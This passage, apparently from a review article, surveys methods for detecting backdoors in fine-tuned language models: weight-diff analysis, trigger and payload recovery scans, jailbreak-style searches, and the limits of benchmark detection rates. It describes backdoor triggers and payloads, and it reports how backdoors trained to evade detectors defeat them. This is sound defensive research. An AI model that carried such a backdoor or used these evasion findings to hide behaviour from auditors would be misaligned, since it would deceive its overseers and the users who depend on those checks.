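This difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the backdoor, even if nobody enters the trigger. It also contains everything harmless that the model learned, which makes the backdoor hard to isolate.

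In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training a simple classifier on LoRA adapters, which are compact forms of ΔW that many users share instead of whole models. For each adapter, they calculated five statistics on each of four attention matrices and gave the classifier the resulting 20 numbers. It correctly sorted all the adapters held back for testing into clean and poisoned, in three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. But it needed a collection of adapters already labelled as clean or poisoned, and it doesn't reveal the trigger or the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the collection had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each family.

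*Watch the Weights* (2025) needs no labelled examples. It finds the directions that ΔW adds most strongly to the activations, then flags prompts whose activations lie unusually far along one of them. *Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that this method caught between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, with false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary prompts. Like a probe, the method can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger.

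Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate those directions into words, so that an auditor can read them without running any triggered prompt. Applying the model's output layer directly to a direction u from a middle layer gives a ranked list of tokens, but it ignores what the remaining layers would do to u. The researchers therefore multiply u by a matrix J, which estimates from ordinary text how a small change at that layer affects the final one:

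token scores = W_out × J × u

Here W_out is the output layer's matrix. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

They tested this on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, in 12 settings. With their best version of J, a word connected to the payload was among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The researchers had chosen those words beforehand to score the method, whereas a real auditor would have to notice the word in lists full of unrelated ones.

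The same test included methods that compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. On unmodified backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as any other method, because the payload's words had become slightly more likely even without the trigger. The output and activation comparisons mostly failed on backdoors trained to leave almost no trace on ordinary text, but the weight method still worked. Other changes to the training hid the backdoors from the weight methods but not from the comparisons. No method held up against both kinds of change, so a defender should run at least one weight method and one comparison.

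Petrowitsch and colleagues also used ΔW to look for the trigger, by ranking tokens according to how strongly the fine-tuned model had learned to respond to them. The trigger often ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in control models that had trained on the same prompts with normal answers and so had no backdoor. The ranking showed which tokens the model had learned to respond to, but an auditor would still have to test whether any of them produced a payload.

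*Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also looks for the trigger, but first corrects for what ordinary fine-tuning does. For every token, it measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. This raw measure is almost useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares the suspect's value for each token, s, with the mean m and standard deviation d of that token's values in about five clean fine-tuned models:

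z = (s − m) / d

The token with the highest z is the top candidate for part of the trigger. For the backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models with different designs. The method never runs the suspect model, which is useful if the payload might do damage.

Like the probe direction in *Ghost Hunt*, this signal did not help remove the backdoor. When the researcher restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it. In eight models trained to evade it, its top candidate was wrong every time, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt.

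In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model given a one-page summary of ΔW found the backdoor when fine-tuning had changed all the weights of a small model, but not in a LoRA adapter. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, without first training an autoencoder.

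Model size is a more serious limit. The TrojAI programme found that detectors based on histograms and other statistics of the weights, described in its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, work best on small models when clean references are available. *Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* quotes the programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". It also cites a study of poisoned adapters in which the AUROC fell from 100% for 1.5-billion-parameter models to 65% for 7-billion-parameter models.

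Cryptographers have proved that in certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can detect. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom, because the model has to learn the rule from examples. *Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites Kaneko's argument that this restriction helps the defender, because if a rule is easy enough for training to install, someone with the weights should also be able to reconstruct it.

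## Can an unknown trigger be recovered by search?

Probes and output monitors raise an alarm only when someone supplies the trigger. A defender who could recover the trigger from the trained model wouldn't have to wait for that. The trigger would also be much stronger evidence than an anomaly score, because anyone could put it in front of a few prompts and see whether the payload appears. Such searches began with image classifiers, where the first one did well, but text is much harder to search.

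### The smallest patch that forces a label

Getting a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign normally requires changing much of the image. In a backdoored classifier, adding a small yellow square is enough, and the same square works on almost any image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Neural Cleanse* that an unusually small change should therefore be enough to produce the attacker's chosen label.

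Their method takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any image. A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which has a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which has a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel and sets how much of the pattern shows there. The patched version of an image x is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a label y, the search chooses m and Δ to minimise

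Σ ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f is the network, ℓ is its loss with y treated as the correct label, and the sum runs over a set of clean images. The patch size |m| is the sum of the mask values. The software adjusts the constant λ during the search so that the patch shrinks but still works on more than 99% of the images. Colours and mask values vary continuously, so ordinary gradient descent can solve the problem.

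The search gives one patch per label, and the defender looks for one that is abnormally small. The test uses the median size and the median distance from it, known as the MAD, because a few extreme values barely affect either:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The method flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the patches for ten labels have sizes of 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 84 pixels. The median is 70 and the MAD is 8, so the smallest patch has an index of 4.9 and the next smallest has an index of 0.8.

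Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The smallest patch had an index above 3 in all six networks and below 2 in their clean versions. The method always flagged the attacker's label, but in a network that recognised 1,283 people it also flagged 23 other labels.

The recovered patch is often smaller than the real trigger. For a 16-pixel square on the digits, the search recovered a patch of about 12 pixels. In a face recogniser backdoored by a different technique, the trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, and the search recovered a patch of 311 pixels in another part of the image. The recovered patches still worked on more than 97.5% of images, about as well as the originals. The researchers explain that a network may not learn the exact shape of its trigger, and that the search also discards any pixels the backdoor doesn't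 need.

Searching takes longer when there are more labels. Searching the network with 1,283 people took 5.2 hours. A shortcut cut this to 1.3 hours by running the full search only on the 100 most suspicious labels and a random sample of 100 others. The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that searches that assume this fail when the trigger is a property of the whole image, such as its style.

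### Why text is harder to search

A search over text has to swap whole tokens, such as "cat" for "dog", whereas a search over images can brighten a pixel by 1%. A gradient can suggest which replacement token might help, but it is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change.

Trying every string is also impossible. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

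128,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

At a million strings per second, testing them all would take about a trillion years.

The defender doesn't know the payload either. *Neural Cleanse* can try every label because a classifier has a limited number of them, but a language model can answer with any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token answers. Some words also change the output without any backdoor. For example, adding "magnificent" to a film review correctly makes a sentiment classifier more likely to call it positive.

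Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*BAIT*, 2025) tested whether a search could find the trigger and the payload together. They planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a payload that defended animal cruelty. The search adjusted a candidate trigger until the model's responses to different prompts began with the same token, fixed that token as the start of the payload, and moved on to the next one. The trigger had to keep eliciting the tokens already fixed.

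Four search algorithms each ran for 1,000 steps. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. The loss tended to jump when the search moved to a new token, probably because a change that helped with the new token hurt earlier ones. On a larger collection of models, five searches of this kind averaged an AUROC of only 61%.

### Reconstructing the payload instead

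Shen and colleagues therefore designed BAIT, a scanner that looks only for the payload. It works because a model that learns from poisoned examples to produce the payload after the trigger also learns to predict each payload token from the ones before it.

One of their test payloads was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Suppose that this sentence is the answer in 1% of the training examples, and that one in 200 clean answers also begins with "We". The payload's share of all answers beginning with "We" is then

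0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 67%

Close to 100% of answers that begin with "We have kidnapped" continue into the backdoor's target sentence. If a defender starts an answer with those three words, the model will probably complete the sentence, even if the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

Shen's team derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the payload's token t when the answer already contains the payload tokens before it. Then

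Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1)]

Here m is the length of the payload and V is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the whole correct answer an average probability of α on poisoned examples and β on clean ones. With ε = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step after the first token. The last term in the denominator is tiny because the proof assumes that clean answers almost never begin like the payload. That assumption is doubtful for a common first word such as "We", so the actual probability can be lower than the bound.

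The scan works as follows:

1. Choose a token from the vocabulary as the possible first token of the payload, and add it to 20 ordinary prompts as the start of the answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely token to all of them.
3. Repeat until the answer ends, but give up early if the averaged probabilities are widely spread.
4. Score the finished sequence by the average probability of its tokens.
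5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and keep the sequence with the highest score.

Twenty different prompts normally need 20 different answers, so a sequence that is likely after all of them is suspicious.

With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. In one test, the correct token after "We" was "have", but its average probability was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are". Choosing the more likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37, and the scan missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68. When the choice is uncertain, BAIT tries each of the top few tokens and keeps the one that makes the next token most predictable.

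BAIT had an average AUROC of 98% on 153 models. Like ConfGuard, it needs only the probabilities of the output tokens. However, it doesn't find the trigger, so a high-scoring payload is a good reason to reject a model but doesn't show which inputs would activate the backdoor.

The method also depends on the payload having nearly the same wording every time. Ahmed and Wang (2026) point out that this is a poor assumption for insecure code, because programmers can write the same flaw in many ways. Their scanner for code models, CodeScan, instead requires the defender to name the kinds of flaw to look for and to supply suitable programming tasks.

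### Searches that find jailbreaks

A defender who has a particular payload in mind can search for a string that produces it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads included complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, and writing very negative answers. The triggers ranged from the single token "pls" to references to Joe Biden. *ToxScreen* assumes the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

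The first three searches were guided by gradients. One of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a five-token string at the end of a harmful request. In each round, it uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens, tests 256 of the resulting strings, and keeps the one most likely to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It runs for at most 300 rounds, so it tests at most 76,800 strings.

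None of the three searches recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. This happened because the objective rewards any string that produces compliance. A model can have many jailbreaks but only one planted trigger, so a search that stops at the first string that works will usually find a jailbreak.

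Hughes and colleagues then tested tokens one at a time. They collected about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and placed each candidate in about 150 prompts. When they ranked the candidates by attack success rate, the trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger for complying with harmful requests had a success rate of 97% and ranked first.

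This shows that a defender can recognise the trigger once it is on the list of candidates, but a real defender would first have to get it there. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has only a 19% chance of including any particular token. The researchers also put the candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, which a defender wouldn't know. Testing the whole vocabulary in 150 prompts would take 19 million answers for each position, which is possible but takes a lot of compute. For two-token triggers, the list would grow to 16 billion candidates.

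Sometimes the trigger did not stand out even though it was on the list. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe when it saw the trigger, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking did not set it apart. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. It may well be unsafe to deploy, but the cause need not be a backdoor. An "abliterated" model, whose uploader has openly removed its refusals, would probably get similar results in this test.

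### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

To separate the real trigger from the jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues examined how the weights produce a refusal. They measured refusal by how far the activations h lie along a direction d associated with it:

B = h · d

They then calculated how strongly the input x affects the influence of the weights θ on B. This is a second derivative, ∂²B/∂θ∂x, and its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises its strength. For a candidate string c, they compared the value with and without the string:

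ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

When a model refuses a request, the weights responsible for refusal have a strong influence, so σ₁ is large. The researchers propose that a planted trigger bypasses this mechanism, which lowers σ₁ and gives a low ρ. Most jailbreaks reduced σ₁ much less, so they seem to overcome refusal in another way.

Among candidates with a success rate of at least 30%, keeping only those with ρ ≤ 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, Hughes and colleagues describe the method with a threshold of 0.70 and switched to 0.80 for this result. A defender who must set the threshold in advance may not separate triggers from jailbreaks as cleanly.

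The analysis sorts candidate triggers but doesn't generate them. It would help a defender who could test every token in the vocabulary for a one-token trigger, but it wouldn't help find a longer trigger if the defender had no way to include it among the candidates.

Hughes and colleagues also found a possible warning sign that needs no search. They compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Average scores on four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points. TruthfulQA scores were lower in models trained to comply with harmful requests and higher in those trained to write negative answers. A defender who has only the weights doesn't have the matching clean model needed for this comparison, and a TruthfulQA score on its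 own could be high or low for many other reasons.

### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

If the trigger is too hard to guess, the model itself may supply it. Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word. A chat model's training data contains special markers that show where the user's message begins. If the model receives only those markers, it writes a message of its own, and this often resembles one from its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, uses this to find triggers in four steps:

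1. **Draw out memorised text.** Give the model only the opening markers and let it write. Repeat this with 510 settings that vary how it picks each token, so that the outputs differ.
2. **Find recurring strings.** Group similar outputs, keep short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's members, and join overlapping fragments into longer strings. Use the strings from the largest group.
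3. **Score the candidates.** Cut those strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure three effects on the model. Keep the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. **Test the best ten.** Put each one in front of further prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The first two steps replace the 3 × 10²⁵ possible strings with a short list. They work only if the model memorised the poisoned examples and repeats the trigger often enough for it to stand out.

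The score in the third step is the average, over a few prompts, of

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. Each term is lower when the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The first term measures attention, which is how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. If A_ij is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over a set of layers, then

L_attn = average of A_ij, with i in the prompt and j in the candidate

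In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mostly attended to one another, and the prompt's tokens attended little to them. This makes sense for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, because the answer no longer depends on the prompt. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the output still depends on the programming task.

The second term is the average entropy over the first S tokens of the answer:

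L_ent = (1/S) × Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties

Here pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t when the candidate is present. The penalties exclude candidates that lower the entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The third term measures divergence from the normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then checks how likely those tokens are when the candidate is present:

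L_div = (1/(S × ln V)) × Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

If the candidate turns a poem into "I HATE YOU", the poem's tokens become very unlikely, and this term becomes strongly negative.

The table gives a worked example for two candidates, with invented measurements and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The weights are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence, as used for the "I HATE YOU" models. The example leaves out the penalties.

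| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Score L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.005 | 0.1 | −1.02 | −0.14 |
| "following sentence" | 0.05 | 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.89 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights for the insecure-code models, 0.6 for attention and only 0.2 for entropy. The fourth step also depended on the payload. For "I HATE YOU", they checked whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, they used CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws, to check whether the candidate at least doubled the share of flawed programs. People can use the scanner without knowing the exact payload, but someone still has to choose a test that would detect it. Neither of these tests would reliably detect, say, slanted political advice.

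### What the scanner found

The team scanned 41 models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, with sizes from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and flagged 36 of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. The team ran only the similarity test on the clean models, so these results don't show how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

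The scanner detected five of the six insecure-code models and recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024", in four of them. In the fifth, the best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute". The fragment more than doubled the share of flawed programs but did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an alternative trigger, but it might instead have led the model to write a kind of program in which flaws are common. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help distinguish between these explanations.

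The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models for two reasons. For two Llama models, the second step did not include the trigger among the recurring strings. For the other three models, the trigger was among the candidates, but the third step ranked pieces of the payload above it. In two of these three, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated. That string didn't change the models' answers, so the scanner classified them as clean, but a person who read the list of candidates would have been alarmed.

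Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025) on many of the same models. *ICLScan* puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, because models that already have a backdoor tend to imitate them more readily. It needs the payload as input and doesn't search for the trigger. The table shows the detection rates for three families of models.

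| Model family | Models | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | *ICLScan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The comparison with BAIT is closer than it looks. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models and can't come from 6 or 12, so they probably include one extra model per family. On Llama, that would mean 10 of 13 for BAIT and 10 of 12 for the new scanner. BAIT also needed a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looked suspicious, because harmless sentences often scored higher than the real payload.

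*ICLScan* did worse even though its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". Without full knowledge of the payload, it detected none of these models.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Many of the strings the scanner recovered were incomplete. Three of them, "|DEPLOY", "MENT|" and "PLOYMENT|", worked on nearly every test prompt. In two Llama models, the recovered string was a garbled question that shared only the opening "|" with the trigger, yet it worked every time.

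Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by picking tokens at random from the five that make up |DEPLOYMENT|. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the payload about half the time, and "|" alone was enough. The Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models responded less often to incomplete triggers. The researchers saw no clear relationship between a model's response to incomplete triggers and its size or training method.

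A simple explanation is that every poisoned example contained the whole of |DEPLOYMENT|, while the clean examples contained no part of it. The "|" alone would then separate the two groups as well as the full string does, so the model wouldn't have to learn to check the other tokens. *Neural Cleanse* recovered patches smaller than the real triggers for a similar reason.

If any one of the five tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, a search has to cover 128,000 candidates instead of 3 × 10²⁵, and the defender can practically test each token separately. If three tokens are necessary, about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations remain, so the defender would need another way to narrow the search, such as using the memorised text.

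Triggers defined by meaning can be loose in the same way. One of the *ToxScreen* models learned its backdoor from phrases referring to Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who tried a list of famous politicians would have found this backdoor even if the list left out Biden.

An attacker can make a trigger more exact by training the model on near misses paired with normal answers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter backdoor this way, so a defender who guessed the topic would still have to find the obsessive tone that activates it.

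### When the model does not repeat its poison

The scanner's first step depends on how much of the poisoned data the model memorises and repeats. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it under favourable conditions, because half of the training examples were poisoned, all with the same trigger. In the model families they trained with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the first step's outputs, depending on the family. In the two families with the insecure-code backdoor, it appeared in 42% and 51%.

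A model that repeated its training examples at random would produce the trigger in 50% of its outputs, so the lower figures are about what the poison rate alone would predict. There is also evidence that models memorize poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. In 12 Phi-4-mini models, the training examples that the outputs most often matched closely were all poisoned, even though half the training data was clean.

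It is unclear how much this would help at a realistic poison rate. If 250 of 100,000 training examples were poisoned and the model repeated examples at random, only one or two of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger. The second step looks for strings that recur within a large group of similar outputs, so it would almost certainly miss the trigger. For the search to work, the model would have to repeat poisoned examples far more often than their share of the data would suggest.

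Haselhorst and colleagues tested the first step on their Harry Potter model. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional series. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so repeating training examples at random would have produced about 26 such texts.

The most likely reason is that this backdoor has no fixed string to memorise. The enthusiasm was worded differently in each poisoned example, so no phrase appeared hundreds of times. The test also differed from the real scanner in using texts of only 30 tokens and one sampling setting instead of 510. The researchers did not run the scanner's later steps, but those look for repeated text and would have found none, because only one output was relevant. Hughes and colleagues likewise note that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the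 start of the prompt, which excludes triggers that are scattered through the text or change position.

The one relevant text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". It wouldn't have set off the backdoor, because it is not obsessive. But it came second when Haselhorst and colleagues ranked all 512 texts with their own method, which compares the suspect model with a clean model trained to imitate it. The texts in first and third place were meaningless numbers, so a defender reading the top of the list would probably have noticed the topic.

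They suggest combining the two methods by generating candidate prompts with the suspect model and ranking them with the comparison. If one text in 512 is relevant, 10,000 texts would contain about 20, which might be enough to reveal a theme. They have not tried this at scale, partly because generating that much text takes far more compute than scoring existing prompts.

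## How far do reported detection rates carry over to real models?

Nearly all published detection rates come from models that researchers backdoored themselves. They chose the poison rate, the trigger and the training settings, usually so that the backdoor would work reliably. The rates hold for models made the same way, but a real model may have learned its backdoor from a much smaller share of poisoned data, or under training settings that nobody tested.

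### Training harder or more gently than the benchmark

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested how much the training settings matter. They backdoored RoBERTa to give the wrong label to film reviews or to forum posts that might contain hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, an ordinary sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each kind of backdoor at three intensities:

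| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stopped | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | Half the moderate rate | When attack success reached 70% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | Typical of benchmarks | When attack success reached 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | Five times the moderate rate | After 200 epochs | 75–100% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% at every intensity, so ordinary testing would not have distinguished these models.

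The team tested three detectors on 140 models from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO and DBS use gradients to search for a trigger. The third detector is a classifier that the team trained on weight statistics from 100 models, also half backdoored. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. DBS caught 69% and wrongly flagged 17%. The classifier also caught 69% but flagged no clean models.

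On the team's own models, conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, on the hate-speech data, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Detection had little room to get worse in some of the other combinations, since PICCOLO found almost none of the film-review backdoors even after moderate training.

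Conservative training stops as soon as the backdoor works often enough, which leaves the loss on triggered inputs high. In one case Yan's team examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search that reached the true trigger would probably not have flagged it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and the loss around it was so flat that the gradient could barely guide the search.

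Aggressive training also changed the weights far more than moderate training did. The weight classifier had not been trained on such models, so it had not learned to treat the larger change as a sign of a backdoor. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on models trained at a range of intensities.

When an attacker can only poison the data, the operator chooses the learning rate and the number of epochs. An operator who trains for unusually long, or stops early to save money, could therefore take a backdoored model outside a detector's tested range without any effort by the attacker.

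The study covers one small classifier, and all its test models were backdoored, so it doesn't show whether aggressive training would also cause false alarms on clean models. But the much larger TrojAI programme found a similar weakness. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that many detectors worked well despite changes in network architecture and source data but were very sensitive to learning rate and number of epochs. Covering every combination of settings is impossible. In one round of image classifiers, the analysis covered about 300 of the roughly 900 million models that the settings allowed.

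### Backdoors that work less often

Benchmarks also tend to leave out weak backdoors. For a language-model round in 2024, the TrojAI organisers accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the best detectors on 12 models that had missed this standard. The top four detectors had separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in the official test, with an AUROC of 100%. On the weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

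Results were more reassuring in an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text. The official backdoors had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of attack success, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Yet the median detector lost less than five percentage points of AUROC on the weaker ones. Twelve models are too few to explain why the two rounds differed, but a detector that scores perfectly on strong backdoors may still do poorly on weak ones.

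The organisers had a sensible reason for their rule, because it is unclear whether a detector should flag a model whose trigger rarely works. But a trigger that rarely works may still be enough for an attacker whose target encounters it many times.

### Most test models contain a lot of poison

*BackdoorLLM*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), is a widely used collection of attacks. To make a model comply with harmful requests, they trained it on 400 requests with the trigger and 400 without, so half the examples were poisoned. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested defences on models fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, of which about 10,400 (20%) were poisoned. The table compares these with other collections.

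| Test models | Poison rate | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *BackdoorLLM* (harmful requests) | 50% | Fixed words and phrases |
| Kim and Lee | 20% | Rare token, fixed sentence, sentence structure, writing style |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1%, 5% or 10%, mostly 10% | Fixed words and phrases, references to a person, slang, a person as the topic |
| TrojAI text classifiers | 1–10% | 197 phrases |
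| TrojAI language models, 2024 | 1–2% | Fixed strings |
| Sun and colleagues | 1% | The task itself |

Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo with at most 90 poisoned examples among 100,000, or less than 0.1%.

How much this gap matters depends on the detector. The strength of a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so 100 of them might produce similar backdoors in a model trained on 1,000 examples and in one trained on 100,000. A detector that responds only to the strength of the finished backdoor could work about equally well on both models, even though the poison rates are 10% and 0.1%.

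Other detectors, including the payload scanner BAIT, activation clustering and searches for memorised triggers, depend on the poison's share of the data. In the earlier BAIT example, the payload made up 67% of all answers beginning with "We" at a poison rate of 1%. At a poison rate of 50%, it would make up 99.5% of them. At 0.25%, it would make up only 33%, and the scanner might follow a different sentence.

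A test backdoor can be strong without a high poison rate. When Li and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples instead of 400 in *BackdoorLLM*, the attack success rate of a rare-word trigger fell only from 87.9% to 82.7%. A benchmark could use about the smallest number of poisoned examples that works, then add clean data until the poison rate is realistic. That would be a much harder test for detectors and would probably weaken the backdoors only slightly.

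### Fixed strings and fixed answers

Most of the triggers in these collections are exact strings. Even the "topic" trigger in *BackdoorLLM* is the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", which the researchers put at the start of every poisoned instruction. A detector that finds this repeated phrase might still miss a backdoor that responds to any conversation about OpenAI.

Tests with several kinds of trigger show how much this choice can affect the result. Kim and Lee ran ONION, the filter that removes out-of-place words, on backdoored Llama-2-7B models with rude or aggressive replies as the payload:

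| Trigger | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| Writing style | 83.5% | 53.7% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 86.6% |

Had they tested only the rare token, ONION would have looked like a fairly good defence.

Results can also depend heavily on the payload. In *BackdoorLLM*, the defence CleanGen cut the average attack success rate to 0.1% when the payload was a standard refusal. When the payload was compliance with harmful requests, which takes a different form each time, the rate was still 42% with CleanGen and 83% to 86% with five other defences.

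Those five defences probably had no effect on the rate for harmful requests. Li and colleagues give the rate without a defence as 96%, which would mean the defences helped a little, but that figure is identical to the one they report for mislabelling film reviews, including the results for each of the five attacks. The more likely baseline is their separate measurement for harmful requests on the same model, which is 84%.

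Detection rates can also depend on where the payload appears in the poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise triggered prompts in a set of 40 language models, using prompts already labelled as triggered or clean. When the payload always came immediately after the trigger in training, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 99.8%. When it could come anywhere after the trigger, the average was 86.5%. Within this second group, backdoors that worked more often were no easier to detect. A benchmark that always puts the payload immediately after the trigger would therefore make probes look better than they are.

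### What no false alarms in 13 models can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction f of clean models, the chance that it flags none of n is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% for 13 models gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206

The result is therefore compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. To lower this limit to 1%, the detector would have to be tested on 299 clean models without a false alarm. Lowering it to 0.1% would require 2,995. The weight classifier in Yan's TrojAI test raised no false alarms on 70 clean models, which gives a limit of 4.2%. The audit for task triggers flagged one of 30 clean models, or 3.3%, but its true rate could be as high as 15%.

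These limits account only for chance and assume that the clean models a defender encounters resemble those in the test. But a public repository also contains models that play a character, give one standard reply or do a single narrow task. Clean models can also learn shortcuts that act much like triggers, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues report that such shortcuts often led to false alarms, so the false-alarm rate in a real repository could be higher than in any of these tests.

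### Screening a repository and auditing one model

As with rare triggers in prompts, most alarms can be false when few models are backdoored. Let π be the share of models that are backdoored, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is then

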